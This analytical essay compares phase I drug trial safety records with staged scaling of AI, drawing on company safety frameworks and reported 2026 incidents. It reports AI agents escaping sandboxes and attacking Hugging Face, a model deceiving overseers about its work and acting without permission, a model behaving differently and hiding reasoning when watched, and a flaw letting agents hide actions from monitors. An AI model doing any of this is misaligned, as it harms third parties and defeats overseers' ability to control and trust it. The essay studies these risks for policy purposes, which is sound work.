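Anthropic published the first policy of this type in 2023. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with provisions for external review. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the basic design principle of the 2026 rewrite and says the rewrite broke promises people had relied on. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company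 to admit its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023 (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

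In September 2026 OpenAI added guidance on safety cases for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the case, each with a veto, and a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it does not claim to have rigorous ones yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

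The Rennes protocol had no rule for halting doses already under way, and the automatic pause would fill that kind of gap.

### What happened in 2026?

In July OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026)).

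OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It had also found that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It released Astra in September. On 20 September another model that was still in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). Later that month it cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

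In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted it (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026).

One can read these events as successes for staging. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, because internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more likely to continue without permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems gave those reasons to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI also gave a few employees access to a model built for long tasks, saw failures that its tests had missed, and withdrew access. It turned the failures into new tests before restoring limited access, and in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) it credits "the value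 of iterative deployment". Both cases resemble the SEP-786 trial, which Septerna stopped after two abnormal blood tests and before anyone had a lasting injury.

The July attack supports the opposite reading. It happened in the research stage, before any decision about release, and it hit a company that had not agreed to take part. The London trial failed similarly, because the harm came at the first dose and no later check could have prevented it. TeGenero had relied on its starting dose, as OpenAI had on its sandbox, the sealed environment the agents ran in. OpenAI has since said the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

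The release of GPT-6 Astra also supports the pessimistic reading. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that safety testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A safety review hasn't worked as a stopping rule if the developer releases the model despite an inconclusive result. Rodriguez also notes that since 2025 OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

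OpenAI later replayed the record of the July attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). But OpenAI had improved its monitoring after the attack, when it knew what to look for. The researchers who designed a laboratory test for TGN1412 after the London trial had the same advantage. The September escape is a better test of the system because it was a new event. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

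On this evidence, the later checks worked better than the first. But cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a fairly easy decision, because a model that misreports its own work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the cancellation as a normal business decision, since the model would not have been good for users. A model that customers want but whose safety is uncertain is a harder test, and GPT-6 Astra was closer to that.

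The training pauses are stronger evidence of restraint because they set the companies back. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*).

### If escalation earned the record

If careful escalation is the main reason so few volunteers come to harm, the record would support scaling AI in stages only where harm, as in these trials, grows gradually, appears quickly, shows up in something staff measure, and can be reversed or treated.

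The first condition is doubtful because AI has no good equivalent of a dose. In a phase I trial the compound stays the same and only the amount changes, so the effect of 10 mg is some guide to that of 20 mg. The closest AI parallel is probably GPT-2, which OpenAI released over nine months in 2019, starting with less powerful versions and looking for problems between releases. *Staged release* notes that the term has since become vaguer. Developers now mostly release new models, and each is more like a new compound from the same chemical family than a higher dose of the old one. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it did what people wanted, so good results at one step may not carry over to the next.

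As a partial substitute for a dose scale, OpenAI has proposed basing capability thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Perplexity has two limitations that milligrams do not. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

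Harm from AI sometimes appears quickly, as in September, but the failures of OpenAI's long-task model emerged only when employees used it. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build a more capable one. He likens the wait to a "control rod" (Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Anthropic's wait is 14 days. Either wait would slow development and leave more time for testing, but neither would reveal a problem that takes longer to appear, just as a one-day wait after a sentinel dose would not have revealed the harm in Rennes.

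AI differs most from drugs in measurement. Volunteers sometimes hide symptoms to stay in a trial, but they can't hide a raised liver enzyme from a blood test. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model behaves differently when it detects one. OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows, so monitoring may be weakest at the later steps, where developers need it most.

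Outside reviewers have also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, discovered a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

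Developers can stop a model faster than a doctor can clear a drug from the blood. OpenAI says it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. But stopping a model doesn't undo what it has already done, such as breaking into a company's systems. A bad dose in a phase I trial can injure only the six or so people who take it, while an AI test has no such limit if the sandbox fails. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

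### If the compounds were mild

If instead few volunteers come to harm because most compounds are mild at the doses they receive, we can infer little about AI from the record, since developers intend each new generation of models to be more capable than the last. Bayer mostly stopped its repeated doses at the top of the range it expected patients to need. A company developing a blood-pressure drug has no commercial reason to test ten times the useful dose.

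Drug researchers look for a gap between the dose that helps and the dose that harms. Some AI capabilities have no such gap, because the skill that lets a model find a software flaw for engineers to fix also lets it exploit the flaw. In October OpenAI reported that, in a test, it had set its own agents to attack its research systems, and they had found unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*). OpenAI used the results to repair its defences, but agents with other instructions could have used the same flaws in a real attack.

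Cancer trials may therefore be a closer parallel than healthy-volunteer trials, since cancer researchers have traditionally kept raising the dose until it became toxic. Their record is much worse. In the phase I trials that Waligora and colleagues pooled, where most patients were children, the drugs killed an estimated 1 in 48 patients, although raising doses too quickly was probably not the cause. The parallel is loose, because those patients were already gravely ill and AI developers aren't trying to find the point at which a model does harm. But the cancer trials show that testing in careful steps doesn't guarantee a low rate of harm when the thing being tested is dangerous.

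Drug companies also screen out many dangerous compounds before anyone takes them, and they can switch to a different molecule when one fails, as Septerna could after SEP-786. OpenAI, by contrast, hopes to train future models from the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. Further training may correct the deception, but if the base model contributed to it, the problem could return in a later version.

A limit on capability would make AI more like the drugs in healthy-volunteer trials. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI can exceed human abilities, which the industry could raise as its confidence in safety methods grows. They left open who would enforce it. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, wants to ban systems that people can't control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers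 Warn* (2026). Under either policy, developers would no longer have to extrapolate from weaker systems to much stronger ones, which is where the phase I record is least useful.

### If harm went uncounted

The third possibility is that phase I trials look safe partly because much of the harm goes unreported. If so, the lesson for AI would be about reporting, and it would apply whether or not developers work in stages. The most trustworthy figures on volunteers came from research units' own files, which included trials of drugs the company had abandoned.

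AI incidents can go uncounted too. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. A count at the start of July would probably have missed these breaches. A company that reports no incidents may have had none or may not have searched its records.

Developers also decide most of what outsiders learn. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training it delayed or will see the day it starts. The post accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic also mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's perplexity figures either, because they come from its internal code.

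Amodei has proposed that companies report serious incidents promptly and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised such access, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully delivered it, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

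Drug regulators receive reports of serious, unexpected reactions but do not routinely publish them, so a duty to report is not enough to inform the public. Similar rules for AI would help a regulator spot a pattern across companies, but would not let anyone else calculate a rate of harm.

### Twenty releases without a catastrophe

Suppose a company has released twenty models and none has caused a catastrophe. If every release carried the same risk, independently of the others, the highest risk compatible with that record at the usual 95% level is

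1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, or about 14% per release.

The true risk could be far lower, but twenty releases are too few to show it. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 releases without a catastrophe, or about 25 years at one a month.

Even the 14% applies to the next release only if it resembles the last twenty. The early releases are weaker evidence about the next one if models become more dangerous as they become more capable, and stronger evidence if safeguards improve faster than capability. The table shows how much this assumption matters.

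| How the risk changes from one release to the next | Highest plausible risk for release 21 |
|---|---|
| Falls by a tenth | 4% |
| Stays the same | 14% |
| Rises by a tenth | 32% |
| Rises by a fifth | 53% |
| Doubles | No limit |

The last row is easy to check. If release 21 were certain to cause a catastrophe and the risk had doubled each time, release 20 would have had a 50% risk, release 19 a 25% risk, and so on back to the first. The chance of getting through all twenty would be 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 and so on, or about 29%, so a clean record would be unsurprising even if the next release were certain to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and we can't determine that from the record of past releases.

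Twenty releases may also count as fewer than twenty independent tests, because models that share a base model or a training method are likely to share faults, much as six men who take the same drug are likely to react in the same way. If the twenty releases came from five base models, and each base model counted as one test, the limit assuming a constant risk would be 45% per base model.

A count of releases also leaves out anything that goes wrong before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the attack would not appear in the company's release record.
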